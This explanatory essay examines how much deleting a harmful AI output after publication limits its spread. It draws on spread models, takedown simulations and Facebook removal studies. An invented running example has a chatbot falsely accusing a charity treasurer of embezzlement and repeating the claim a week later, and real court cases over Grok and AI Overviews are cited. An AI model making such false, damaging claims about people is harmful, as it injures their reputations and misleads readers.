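# Does deleting a harmful AI output after publication limit its spread?

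## What deletion can and cannot reach

AI systems publish text and images through their own social media accounts and in the summaries at the top of search results. Some of this output is false, defamatory, hateful or abusive, and the usual response is takedown, in which the author, the AI developer or the platform removes content after publication from the place where it appeared. Social networks have taken down human-made posts for years, and most of what researchers know about the effects of takedown comes from those posts. The size of the effect matters to the people an output harms and to developers, who may release a system they know will sometimes produce harmful output, assuming they can delete the worst of it quickly.

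### One accusation, followed through

Suppose a chatbot has an account on a social network, where anyone can ask it a question by tagging it. A local newspaper posts that money has gone missing from a school charity. At 9:00 a.m., a reader tags the chatbot under the post and asks who took the money. The chatbot replies that Nora Feld, the charity's treasurer, has a conviction for embezzlement. Feld is the treasurer, but she has no conviction, and no document alleges one. The company could check the reply while it is still only on its servers, but it doesn't, and by 9:03 the reply is public.

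In the first hour, about forty people see the reply. Then a user with a large following reposts it, and thousands of people see it. Somebody sends a screenshot to a parents' group on a messaging service. After lunch, a news site runs a story about the accusation and quotes it in full. Feld complains to the company at two, and an employee deletes the reply at five. By then, 18,000 people have seen it on the network. The deletion doesn't remove the screenshot or the article. A week later, a different reader asks about the charity, and the chatbot posts the accusation again in different words.

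Feld and her charity are invented, and the repost makes her case unusual. Most replies of this sort never reach anyone beyond the first hour's audience. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, in the spring of 2025. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies.

### Seen, prevented, believed

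The only measure of what the deletion achieved is how many more people would have seen the accusation if nobody had deleted it. That is a separate question from how many people saw it before five o'clock, or what those who saw it believe about Feld now. Each of the three needs different evidence.

A platform can usually measure how large an audience a post had before it was removed, even if outsiders cannot. It can measure reach (the number of different people who saw the post), impressions (the number of times it was seen), or prevalence (its share of everything in circulation). Deletion can only affect later views, so a high figure before removal means that the post spread fast or the company acted late.

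By preventing those later views, deletion cuts the post's total audience by a share of 1 − S/T, where S is the audience at the moment of removal and T is the audience the post would have had if left alone. In Feld's case, S is 18,000. If the reply would have stopped at 20,000, deletion kept it from 2,000 people, a tenth of the total. If it would have reached 36,000, deletion halved its audience. The count at five o'clock is the same either way. Edelson, Kovba and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation*, call this share prevented dissemination when T is a post's predicted total engagement (likes, comments and shares).

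Nobody can observe T for a deleted post, because deletion cuts the record short, so it has to be estimated. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, estimated it for Facebook posts by American news pages. For each deleted post, they averaged the engagement that surviving posts from the same page gained at each step after publication, then added up the average gains from the point when the deleted post was last seen. They calculated separate averages for viral posts. To test the method, they treated 10,000 posts that were still up as if they had been deleted. The predicted totals were within 3.2 percent of the actual totals for ordinary posts and 4.5 percent for viral ones, although predictions for single posts were less accurate.

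That is good enough for thousands of posts from news pages, but it would be much less reliable for Feld's reply. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues found in *Grok in the Wild* that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer 48 hours after posting, while the mean was 147. A small minority of replies must therefore account for much of the viewing, and there are few similar replies to compare with one that a popular account has reposted. The posts that companies delete are also not a random sample of the posts they host, since people complain about posts partly because they are spreading.

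Even a good estimate of T covers only one post, while Feld cares about the claim. Someone who never sees the deleted reply may still see the screenshot or look for the same claim elsewhere. Something similar may have happened on a large scale with anti-vaccine content on Facebook. According to *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022), engagement with anti-vaccine pages repeatedly returned to its earlier trend after Facebook began removing such content, and engagement in groups rose to an average of 52 percent above trend. Total exposure may not have fallen, even though the removed posts had stopped spreading.

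The 18,000 people who read the accusation may still believe it after it is deleted. They get no notice of the deletion, and most will never learn of it. Telling them would help, though perhaps not completely. People tend to keep reasoning from a claim after being told it is false, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The effect is well established for claims about events, but the evidence is patchier for claims about a person. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) gave participants a damaging statement about a fictitious man named John, then retracted it. A small effect on his reputation survived in one of their three experiments, and in the other two people discounted the statement fully. That is fairly encouraging for Feld, but everyone in the retraction group was shown the retraction within minutes, and deletion alone doesn't give readers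 a retraction.

### Who can do what

Takedown is one of several things that people can do about a harmful output, and they do not all lie in the same hands.

| Measure | What happens | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-publication gating | A check runs before anyone can see the output, and the system blocks, holds or changes an output that fails | The developer, or a platform that screens posts before showing them |
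| Takedown | The content disappears from the place where it appeared | The developer, the platform or whoever controls the account; other users can only report it |
| Reduced visibility | The post stays up, but fewer people see it, or see it less often | The platform |
| Correction | A public statement says that the claim was wrong, whether or not the original stays up | Anyone, though the developer and the platform are best placed to reach the original audience |
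| Retraction | The author or publisher formally withdraws the claim, with a notice | The developer, for an account it runs |

Reduced visibility is the least familiar of these. Howard and Kira (2026) call it demotion in *Remove or Reduce*. A platform can rank a post lower, leave it out of recommendations or drop it from search results. Platforms rank everything, and most posts sink because the software predicts that a given user will not care for them. With demotion, the platform has judged a category of content harmful and shows it less to everybody. In Feld's case, demotion would have been possible at ten o'clock, before anyone had settled whether the accusation was true.

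Users have a little more power than the table suggests. Mei and colleagues could not retrieve about 15 percent of their sample of Grok replies when they checked again after 48 hours, some of which had been deleted. Spot checks of the deleted replies showed that the user's prompt was usually gone too, so users cleaning up their threads may account for a fair number of the removals.

A court acts indirectly, by ordering a company to do something or not to do it. In LG Hamburg (2025), the Regional Court in Hamburg forbade xAI to repeat a false claim that the Grok account had posted about a German association's funding, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The post was still online when the court issued the order, seven weeks after it first appeared. Such an order binds the company named in it, not the parents who hold the screenshot of Feld's accusation.

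### Deleting the post, repairing the system

The employee deleted the reply at five o'clock, but this did not change the chatbot. The reply was an entry in the network's database, so it was easy to delete. The language model that produced it has no entry for Nora Feld to delete, because its behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters set during training.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, explain why repairing a model is harder. A developer can remove data from a model by retraining it on a dataset that lacks that data, but this is expensive and doesn't guarantee what the model will produce. A model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman may still draw something that looks like him, because it generalises from everything else it has learned. Feld's problem is worse because no document accuses her, which leaves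 nothing to remove. The model combined a name, a job and a question about missing money into a plausible sentence.

The alternative is to leave the model as it is and suppress the output, for instance with a filter that blocks any reply linking Feld to a crime. Bogen and colleagues regard such methods as useful but necessarily imperfect. A filter that looks for her name would miss "the charity's treasurer", and it might also block a reply explaining that she has been falsely accused. *Position* (2026) objects to calling both data removal and output suppression "unlearning", because they need different tests. A developer can check data removal by comparing the model with one retrained without that data. Suppression enforces a rule about what the model may say, which is a design choice, so the only test is whether the model follows the rule.

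Takedown and repair also address different parts of the harm. Repair might have prevented the second accusation, a week later, but it would not have affected the first accusation or the screenshot.

### When the author is an AI system

Much of this would also be true if a person had written the post, but a person writes far fewer posts than Grok. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. Over the following months, the account answered about 62 percent of such requests. At that rate, it would have posted more than four million replies that week. If, purely for illustration, one reply in 100,000 falsely accused a real person, that would be more than forty false accusations in a week. Most would be read by a couple of dozen people and reported by none of them, and the few that spread widely would look the same as the rest when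 they first appeared.

Harmful outputs from the same model may also share a cause. A human author who learns that a claim is false can stop making it, but deleting individual posts does not fix a fault in the model, which will keep producing similar outputs as long as people ask similar questions. Because the wording varies slightly each time, software that looks for exact copies of a known bad post will not catch them all.

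Some outputs never become posts. As Bobek and colleagues point out, most AI assistants on social platforms talk to one user in private. If a chatbot tells a single employer in a private chat that Feld is an embezzler, the employer has read the claim before anyone could react. Here S equals T from the start, and deletion prevents nothing unless the employer was going to pass the chat on. The chat could still do Feld more harm than the public reply if the employer was about to hire her.

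Perhaps the sharpest difference from deleting a human post is that a chatbot may repeat the accusation whenever someone asks the question again, and the company may not be able to promise that it won't. A Munich court considered this problem in May 2026, in a case about the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search links. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) describes how two publishers found summaries falsely tying them to fraud and sent Google a warning letter on February 2. A search eight days later still produced a similar text. Google told the court that the wording had since disappeared after a revision of the system. The judges granted most of the injunction anyway, because recurrence "cannot be reliably ruled out". The ruling is preliminary and open to appeal, but its reasoning fits the technology, since the disappearance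 of one text is weak evidence that the system won't generate a similar one.

### The kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe the same post both deleted and left up, so the evidence on how much spread deletion prevents is indirect. Mathematical models come closest to a direct comparison, since a researcher can remove a simulated post in one run and leave it up in the next. In the simulations in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), removing illegal content within hours reduces exposure to it, but removing it after delays as long as those that platforms actually recorded does not. The comparison is exact for the simulated network, but how well it applies to a real one depends on how closely the simulated sharing resembles what people do.

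Platform studies examine posts that were actually removed and estimate how many more people would have seen them, as Goldstein and colleagues did. They are the best evidence on how much a typical removal achieves, but they track the original post and can't follow the claim once it leaves the platform. Studies of surviving copies (screenshots, reposts, downloads, archive pages and quotations) can show that content outlived its deletion, but seldom how many people saw it afterwards. Research on retractions and corrections, in science and in psychology experiments, bears on what people believe, which neither view counts nor simulations can measure.

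Almost all of that work concerns things people wrote. Its findings should apply best to an AI output that has become an ordinary public post, since readers can share or screenshot Feld's accusation whoever composed it. They apply least well to private chats and to regeneration, which have no real parallel in human posts. The direct evidence there comes from single incidents in which companies deleted AI outputs, with no comparable outputs that were left up. These incidents can show that a claim survived or came back, but not how far it would have spread if the company had done nothing. Evidence on pre-publication gating has a different gap, because a blocked output has no audience to count. The open questions there are how many harmful outputs the check lets through and how many harmless ones it stops.

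## What models predict when a post is removed late

Deleting the accusation against Feld at ten in the morning instead of five in the afternoon would have prevented more of its spread, but how much more depends on how quickly people stop reacting to a post. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) calculated this effect for Twitter in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*. They used a self-exciting point process, a model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely.

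### One post and its descendants

The events here are posts, and each one triggers replies and reposts at a rate that is highest just after it appears and then falls. Those replies and reposts trigger more posts in the same way. At time t after posting, the rate is proportional to 1/(t + c)^(1 + θ). The constant c is the short wait before users react, which Schneider and Rizoiu set at 30 seconds. Interest fades faster when θ (theta) is larger. Accounts with more followers trigger more reactions, so the model averages over a typical distribution of follower counts.

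Adding up this rate over all time gives n∗, the number of harmful posts that one harmful post directly triggers on average. It works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. On social media n∗ is below 1, because cascades of reposts eventually die out. The original triggers n∗ posts on average, those trigger n∗² more, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − n∗) posts, including the original. If n∗ is 0.75, the average total is four posts, the original and three descendants.

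Removing a post at time Δ (delta) stops it from triggering anything further. By then, the expected number of posts it has triggered directly is

nΔ = n∗ × (1 − (c/(c + Δ))^θ).

Schneider and Rizoiu assume that every harmful descendant also disappears, each when it reaches age Δ. The family then comes to only 1/(1 − nΔ) posts. Harm reduction is the share of the original family that never appears:

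harm reduction = (n∗ − nΔ)/(1 − nΔ).

The formula requires θ, which follows from the half-life, the time by which a post has received half of the direct reactions it will ever get. In this model, the half-life equals c × (2^(1/θ) − 1). The values of n∗ and the half-life are therefore enough to calculate the harm reduction for any takedown delay.

Schneider and Rizoiu estimated both from tweets posted between July and December 2022. For 479,051 posts under the hashtag #climatescam, the median n∗ was 0.75 and the median half-life was 7.48 minutes, which makes θ about 0.25. If removal takes one hour, c/(c + Δ) is 30/3,630, and raising that to the power θ gives 0.30. The post has then already received 70 percent of its direct reactions, so nΔ is 0.52. The family comes to 2.1 posts instead of four, a harm reduction of 47 percent. The same calculation gives a reduction of 58 percent for removal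 at ten minutes and 29 percent at 24 hours.

The second topic was #americafirst, with 278,899 posts. Its n∗ was only 0.44 and its half-life was 13.97 minutes. Removing these posts at 24 hours would reduce harm by about 13 percent. To reach 20 percent, platforms would have to remove them within 2.22 hours, compared with about a week for #climatescam under the formula.

### Why removal after a day still helps

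Removing a post after 24 hours still reduces its predicted spread, even though half the direct reactions arrive within eight minutes. For #climatescam, 14 percent of direct reactions come after the first day, so removal prevents them. Each prevented reaction would have triggered others, and the reactions that do occur are also removed after a day. Every post in the family therefore triggers an average of 0.65 others instead of 0.75. This difference compounds over the generations, so a 14 percent cut in direct reactions shrinks the whole family by 29 percent.

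The compounding is stronger for more viral content. With the same half-life and an n∗ of 0.9, removal at 24 hours would cut harmful offspring by 55 percent. Schneider and Rizoiu therefore advise people who flag harmful content to concentrate on posts with an n∗ above 0.8. The results also vary a lot within a topic. For #climatescam, the reduction from removal at 24 hours ranged from 15 to 50 percent, depending on the stretch of the discussion. In a plain-language account of the work, Rizoiu and Schneider mention only the top of that range, writing that removal after 24 hours could cut harmful offspring "by up to 50%".

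If a post is removed instantly, nΔ is zero and the formula gives a harm reduction of n∗, its maximum. That is 75 percent for #climatescam and 44 percent for #americafirst. Schneider and Rizoiu define harm reduction in words as the share of offspring avoided, which would be 100 percent for instant removal, but their formula also counts the original post, whether or not it is deleted. Leaving out the original raises the day-late figures to 39 percent for #climatescam and 30 percent for #americafirst, so much of the gap between the two topics comes from counting it.

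The ceiling matters for AI outputs because a typical Grok reply triggers no further posts. Its n∗ is probably close to zero, so deleting it, however quickly, would prevent almost none. Deletion might still keep some people from reading the reply, but the formula doesn't count readers.

The tail of the reaction curve is the weakest part of the calculation, and the case for late removal depends heavily on a stretch of it that nobody observed. With the #climatescam values, nearly a quarter of the direct reactions that removal after a day prevents would have come more than a year after the post, but the data cover only six months. If reactions stopped after a week, the harm reduction from removal after a day would fall from 29 to 11 percent, while the reduction from removal at ten minutes would fall only from 58 to 48 percent.

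The formula also fits Feld's case poorly because it averages over many posts, most of which are never reposted by a popular account. If the accusation had spread like a typical #climatescam post, deleting it after eight hours would have reduced its spread by about 35 percent. If she had complained at once and the company had still taken three hours to act, the reduction would have been only 41 percent. But the accusation's spread depended on one repost by a popular account after the first hour. Deleting the reply before that repost would have prevented almost all of the spread, far more than deleting it just afterwards.

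### How fast posts fade

Schneider and Rizoiu's estimated half-lives are shorter than the commonly cited ones. They compare theirs with Scott Graffius's 2023 figures of 24 minutes for Twitter, 105 minutes for Facebook, 20 hours for Instagram and 8.8 days for YouTube. The latest edition of Graffius's *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (2026) gives 52 minutes for X, 86 minutes for Facebook, about 18 hours for Instagram and 10.6 days for YouTube.

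It is hard to know how reliable these popular figures are. Graffius analysed more than 5.6 million posts but describes their sources only in general terms, such as commercial datasets and research databases, so others can't repeat the calculation. In the 2021 edition, Graffius averaged the values when references disagreed. The figure for TikTok is "0 minutes", which can't be true because somebody has to see a video before reacting to it. The Twitter figure more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, and readers can't tell whether this reflects a change in the platform or in the data.

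A more clearly defined measurement exists for Twitter. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets a thousand times over eleven hours, and again after a day. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to collect half of its first-day views, and the mean was 131.6 minutes. The study measured views rather than reactions, and its sample of a few thousand tweets from January 2023 is small.

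In the same study, views grew by no more than 10 percent between the first and third days for two thirds of tweets. With the #climatescam values, direct reactions would grow by about 4 percent over the same period, so the long tail looks plausible for the first few days. Pfeffer and colleagues did not follow tweets for months, so their data can't support the later part of the tail.

Published half-lives are good enough to show that posts on X fade within an hour or two and YouTube videos over days, but they are a poor basis for predicting what removal at a given hour will achieve. Using the measured half-life of 79.5 minutes in the formula, with n∗ still at 0.75, would raise the predicted harm reduction from removing a post a day late from 29 to 50 percent. But c stays at 30 seconds, so the only way to get a longer half-life is to lower θ, which makes the tail implausibly long, with about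 15 percent of direct reactions arriving more than a year after the post.

### When copies escape

The formula also holds only if every harmful descendant is removed on schedule. Enforcement is less consistent in practice, and screenshots are even harder to remove than posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports that keyword searches for severe hate speech on Twitter found explicit violations that were still public when the researchers captured them.

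Schneider and Rizoiu do not model escaped copies, but their formula needs only a small change to include them. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not a result from their paper. Suppose that a share q of the copies escapes removal for good, while the rest disappear at age Δ as before. An escaped copy goes on to trigger n∗ posts, and a removed one triggers nΔ, so the average copy triggers

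m = (1 − q)nΔ + q·n∗.

The original still disappears at time Δ, after triggering nΔ posts. The whole family then contains 1 + nΔ/(1 − m) posts, compared with 1/(1 − n∗) without removal. The #climatescam values give the following harm reductions.

| Takedown delay | No copies escape (q = 0) | Half escape (q = 0.5) | All escape (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 58% | 51% | 35% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 39% | 23% |
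| 24 hours | 29% | 21% | 10% |

When every copy escapes, removal at 24 hours loses about two thirds of its effect. Removal at ten minutes loses only about two fifths, because the original has had less time to produce copies. The right-hand column applies to a developer who can delete only its own post, and for that developer, removal after a day has very little effect. The table assumes that escaped copies spread at the same rate as ordinary posts, but a screenshot in a parents' group could easily spread faster or slower.

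None of these columns accounts for a chatbot that repeats itself. Schneider and Rizoiu's model has a separate background rate for posts that users write without reacting to an earlier post. The second accusation against Feld would count toward that rate and start a new family.

### How long platforms actually take

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on how platforms must handle illegal content, sets no fixed deadline, though Schneider and Rizoiu chose 24 hours because they took that to be the act's limit. The act requires platforms to decide on reports in a "timely manner" and to act "expeditiously", as Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*. The audit of takedown delays mentioned earlier is a later version of that paper.

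The act requires platforms to file a statement of reasons in a public database when they restrict content. Truong and colleagues took the 2024 statements from five platforms, kept those that gave illegality as the reason, and subtracted the posting date from the removal date. They then estimated each platform's mean delay by fitting a curve, on the assumption that a post still online has the same chance of being removed at every moment.

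That assumption fits early removals reasonably well but late ones badly. A post that has gone unnoticed for months has few viewers to report it, so its chance of removal falls over time. Truong and colleagues therefore made a second fit that matches the slowest removals better. The table gives the mean delays from both fits, with the second set converted from their medians.

| Platform | Removals in the data | Mean delay, main fit | Mean delay, fit to slow removals |
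|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 93,358 | 6 days | about 1,760 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days | about 560 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days | about 490 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days | about 520 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days | about 1,130 days |

One fit puts TikTok's mean removal delay at six days and another puts it at almost five years, so they can't both describe a typical removal. Fitted means also vary by type of content, from one to 54 days on TikTok and from 12 to 2,362 days on YouTube. It seems safe to say that many removals take weeks or longer, but not to rank the platforms by these numbers.

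Old content explains some of the long delays. Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, analysed earlier statements from the same database, which opened in September 2023. The mean delay was 457.9 days for content posted before the opening and 3.9 days for content posted afterwards. The second figure is too low, since a post that is only a few months old can't have a delay of a year, but the contrast shows how much a platform's average depends on whether it has been removing old posts.

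The sample is also unusual. Platforms mostly justify removals by their own rules, even when the content may also be illegal. Kaushal and colleagues found that platforms cited illegality as the ground in only 0.2 percent of statements. The 8,613 Facebook removals in the table come from more than 487 million statements. Posts that Facebook never removed are missing, so the true delays could be longer. Truong and colleagues also excluded X because of suspicious patterns in its data, so the sample doesn't cover Grok's posts there.

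Most of the delay seems to come before anyone tells the platform about the content. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours between notification and action. A legal deadline that starts with a notification can't shorten the time before it, and neither can a developer's promise to act within hours of a complaint. Feld, who had a strong reason to notice the accusation, complained five hours after it appeared.

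### A simulated network

To test how such delays affect exposure, Truong and colleagues simulated a network of 10,006 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links, derived from Twitter data. At each step, an active account either writes a new message or reposts one from its feed. Accounts are more likely to repost messages that are appealing, recent or already popular. About 1 percent of new messages are illegal, and a tenth of the accounts write most of them. Illegal messages are no more or less appealing than legal ones. When the platform removes a message, it disappears from every feed at once.

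Each illegal message has the same chance of removal at every step, so a lower chance means a longer mean delay. For each setting, Truong and colleagues ran the simulation 70 times and compared the results with the average of 70 runs without removal. They measured prevalence (averaged over users' feeds), reach and impressions.

With mean delays below about nine hours, removal cut reach, impressions and prevalence by 95 to 100 percent. With a mean delay of one day, it cut reach and impressions by only about 60 percent. The effect on prevalence shrank from 95 percent at nine hours to almost nothing at 46 days. In the main fit, the mean delays for TikTok and Facebook fall between nine hours and 46 days. Those for Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube are longer than 46 days, where removal made no significant difference to prevalence.

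The results hardly changed when Truong and colleagues varied the amount of illegal content, the number of accounts that often post it or the structure of the network. But they didn't vary how quickly messages spread, which is the most important assumption for takedown delay. Truong and colleagues also point out that if illegal content is more appealing than legal content, delay does more damage than they estimated.

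### Why the two models disagree about one day

With the #climatescam values, Schneider and Rizoiu's formula gives removal after nine hours an effect of 34 percent, compared with at least 95 percent in the simulation. After a day, the effect is 29 percent in the formula and about 60 percent in the simulation. After 46 days, the formula gives the larger effect, at 14 percent, while the simulation shows almost no effect on prevalence.

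A small part of this difference comes from how delay is defined. The formula keeps every post up for exactly 24 hours, while the simulation treats one day as an average, with nearly a third of illegal messages disappearing within nine hours. But using the same random delays in the formula raises its result only from 29 to 33 percent.

What the models count matters more. The formula includes the original post, which nobody can prevent, and leaving it out raises the day-late figure to 39 percent. The simulation measures how often people see illegal messages, so removing even the original counts as a success if nobody has seen it yet. Removal is also more thorough in the simulation, where a message and all its reposts disappear together. In the formula, a copy posted just before the original is removed stays up for another 24 hours.

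The two models probably differ most in how quickly posts spread during the first day. Schneider and Rizoiu fitted their curve to the times of real tweets, and under #climatescam half of the direct reactions arrived within eight minutes. The simulation is much coarser. Its accounts post at rates taken from average daily activity, and those rates apply once per step, so a step seems to represent about a day. If so, with a mean delay of nine hours, 15 out of 16 illegal messages (about 94 percent) disappear at each step, which is close to the 95 percent reduction in reach that the simulation produced. With a mean delay of one day, 63 percent disappear at each step, and reach fell by about 60 percent.

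A later version of the simulator has a similar weakness. In *If It Looks Like a User*, Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026) adjusted it to match Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. It reproduced the balance of posts and reposts well, but the median time between a post and its first repost was 4.9 hours in the simulation and about six minutes in the real data. As they say, this hardly matters for their own analysis, which tracks daily totals over four months, but it is a serious problem for a claim about removal within nine hours. If the first repost usually takes five hours, a platform that acts within nine will catch most posts before they have spread far.

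Simulated accounts prefer recent messages, so an old message stops circulating by itself and removing it prevents no further spread. At long delays, the formula's prediction depends mainly on its tail, where interest never reaches zero, so it still predicts some effect from removal after six weeks.

For a chatbot's reply on X, the formula is therefore the better guide to the first day, and the simulation is the better guide to the following weeks. Together they suggest that removal after nine hours prevents perhaps a third of the further posts and removal after several weeks prevents almost none, which is less encouraging than either model alone. This estimate is rough because one model covers posts and the other covers exposure. It also leaves out copies that escape removal, which would make removal less effective still.

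### Removing a claim instead of a post

Both models follow a post and its copies, but a platform could also target the claim itself. Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues (2022) modelled this in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, which studied false and misleading stories about the 2020 American election. Their data were 454 bursts of activity on Twitter, with about 10.5 million posts in total. In their model, each story has a level of virality that rises when accounts with many followers post about it and decays over time. That level determines how many posts appear in the next five minutes. They fitted the model to each burst separately, then simulated the bursts again with various interventions.

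In the most drastic intervention, the platform removes or hides everything that matches the search terms for a story, and no further posts about it appear. This cut the total number of posts by 93.8 percent when it happened 30 minutes after the start of a burst, and by 55.6 percent when it happened after four hours. For the same delays, Schneider and Rizoiu's formula gives reductions of 52 and 39 percent with the #climatescam values. The intervention's reductions are larger because no copies escape and nobody can start the story again.

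Bak-Coleman and colleagues call these assumptions generous, since the platform has to notice the story, check it and find every post about it before the deadline. They also found that the effect drops sharply if the platform acts on only a fifth of the bursts. Even immediate and complete removal would then cut the total by only about a fifth, assuming those bursts were of average size.

In Feld's case, this would mean hiding every post that connects her with the missing money. That would hide the reposts and the second accusation a week later, at least on that network, but it would also hide posts from people defending her. The model counts all posts about a story together, whether they spread a claim or dispute it.

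Slowing a story's spread worked almost as well as removing the story. A 10 percent cut in virality after four hours reduced the total by 45.3 percent, ten percentage points less than complete removal at the same time. Demoting posts about the story would be one way to do this. A prompt that made users 10 percent less likely to share misinformation, applied from the first post, reduced the total by 26.4 percent.

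Bak-Coleman and colleagues then combined modest versions of these measures. The platform slowed 5 percent of the stories after two hours and removed a fifth of those after four hours. It also showed users the 10 percent prompt, kept out the accounts that Twitter had already banned, and banned verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers after three separate incidents. Together, these cut the total by 53.3 percent. A stricter package, with a stronger prompt and faster responses, cut it by 63.0 percent.

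The modest package achieves nearly as much as removing every story completely after four hours, yet it removes only about one story in a hundred. Almost all of its effect must come from the prompts and the bans, which work without anyone first having to spot a particular claim. The estimated effect of the bans may be somewhat too high. Verdolotti and colleagues found that deleting banned accounts from a finished record overstates what a ban achieves, because in a running simulation the remaining users reshare more low-quality content, which offsets part of the ban's effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did rerun each burst, but they drew follower counts from the historical record, so their model leaves little room for other users to change their behaviour.

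Twitter never tested these interventions experimentally, so the percentages are predictions. The model generated 10.8 million posts, close to the real total of 10.4 million, but that only shows that it can describe spread without the new measures. It also covers only bursts of posts, and a quarter of all posts about a story came after its largest burst. An AI developer that doesn't own the platform faces a more immediate difficulty, because it can delete only its own chatbot's post, and in this model removal is the measure that depends most on speed.

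## How much spread real removals prevented

The most detailed measurement of real removals comes from Facebook, where Edelson and colleagues tracked news providers' public posts in English, Ukrainian and Russian in the summer of 2023. They estimate that removal prevented only 24 to 30 percent of the engagement they predicted for the removed posts. Schneider and Rizoiu's formula gives 29 percent for removal after a day. The figures agree partly by luck, because the formula counts further posts while the Facebook estimate counts likes, comments and shares.

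### Watching posts disappear

Facebook doesn't publish when it removes a post, so researchers have to check posts repeatedly to see when they disappear. According to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research*, a Northeastern team followed more than 2.6 million posts from 17,504 pages between June 17 and August 1, checking the English pages every six hours and the others every two. To predict how much more engagement a removed post would have received, the team measured how quickly posts collect engagement and trained a machine learning model on the results.

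The team counted 12,864 English posts (0.7 percent), 2,223 Russian posts (0.5 percent) and 1,071 Ukrainian posts (0.2 percent) that disappeared. Most of them would have gained little more engagement had they stayed up, because the median post collected half of its engagement in three hours, and 83.5 percent of all engagement arrived within 48 hours. Laura Edelson describes the problem as a mismatch between how quickly the feed spreads posts and how slowly moderation removes them.

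Most of the removed posts were spam, so the estimate applies better to clickbait and fraud than to a false accusation. Posts on X also get their views sooner than these posts did. Pfeffer and colleagues found that half of a tweet's first-day views arrive within about 80 minutes. A company that deleted its chatbot's replies at Facebook's pace would probably prevent less than a quarter of their spread.

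### The clean-up after the Capitol riot

In the weeks around January 6, 2021, when a crowd stormed the US Capitol, there was an example of a platform going back to remove older posts. Goldstein and colleagues used daily records of 2,551 American news pages, covering about two million posts published between December 14 and January 15. By September 2021, 10,811 of those posts had disappeared, about a third of them along with 14 entire pages. The rest disappeared individually, and the table groups them by removal date.

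| Removed | Posts | Engagement before removal | Predicted engagement prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 4 | 3,843 | 3.8 million | 21.2% |
| January 4–11 | 1,171 | 3.3 million | 25.8% |
| From January 12 | 2,300 | 3.3 million | 14.9% |
| From January 12, more than 30 hours after posting | 1,075 | 2.5 million | 0.6% |

The first row covers what Goldstein and colleagues treat as normal times. Half of the removed posts were taken down within about 21 hours of publication. Posts on these pages received 90 percent of their engagement in the first 30 hours, so removals at this pace could prevent only about a fifth of engagement.

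On January 11, Facebook announced that it would remove content containing the slogan "Stop the Steal". The next day, it began removing much older posts, which is why the last two rows differ so much. Posts removed more than 30 hours after publication had already received almost all the engagement they would ever get. Excluding them from the January 12 total leaves 1,225 faster removals, which by subtraction prevented roughly 40 percent of predicted engagement. A few viral posts could easily distort that figure, but the difference from 0.6 percent is too large to be due to chance.

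These Facebook numbers are a reason to distrust the long tail in Schneider and Rizoiu's formula, which predicts some benefit from removal even after weeks, and to expect very little from removal after a week or more. With the #climatescam values, the formula puts 13 percent of direct reactions after the first 30 hours, close to the 10 percent on Facebook. But the late removals came about 12 days after publication on average, judging from the reported means, and at that age the formula still leaves 7 percent of reactions to prevent. That is more than ten times what Goldstein and colleagues estimated. The comparison is limited because it sets Facebook pages against a Twitter hashtag.

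Much of the engagement that removal could prevent was on viral posts. In normal times, 61 viral posts received 45 percent of all engagement with removed Facebook posts. Removing one of these prevented an average of 7,289 engagements, compared with 151 for an ordinary post. Yet viral posts stayed up for a mean of 31 hours, compared with about 24 for removed posts overall. In the hour before the typical removal, a viral post gained 1,583 engagements and an ordinary one gained 7.5. For Feld, this means the company should have looked at the accusation as soon as the popular account reposted it, even if nobody had complained.

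### What the Facebook estimates miss

Engagement is a rough measure of exposure. CrowdTangle, the source of Goldstein and colleagues' data, didn't report how many people saw a post. Engagement counts omit someone who reads the accusation against Feld and believes it without reacting, but include a friend's comment defending her. The share of engagement that a removal prevented equals the share of views it prevented only if early and late viewers are equally likely to react. The measure would be almost useless for the typical Grok reply, which gets no engagement.

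The timing of the checks causes two further errors, which bias the estimate in opposite directions. The first makes removal look more effective than it was. A post last seen at noon on Monday may have stayed up until just before noon on Tuesday, but Goldstein and colleagues counted it as gone from Monday noon. They therefore credited removal with preventing some engagement that had probably already happened.

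The other error makes removal look less effective than it is. If Facebook deletes a post before researchers first check the page, the post never enters the data. When researchers check a page every six hours, they have only about a one-in-six chance of recording a post that lasts one hour. These fast removals prevent the most spread, because a typical post takes three hours to get half of its engagement. Both studies therefore measure the effect of removal only on posts that stay up long enough for outside researchers to find them.

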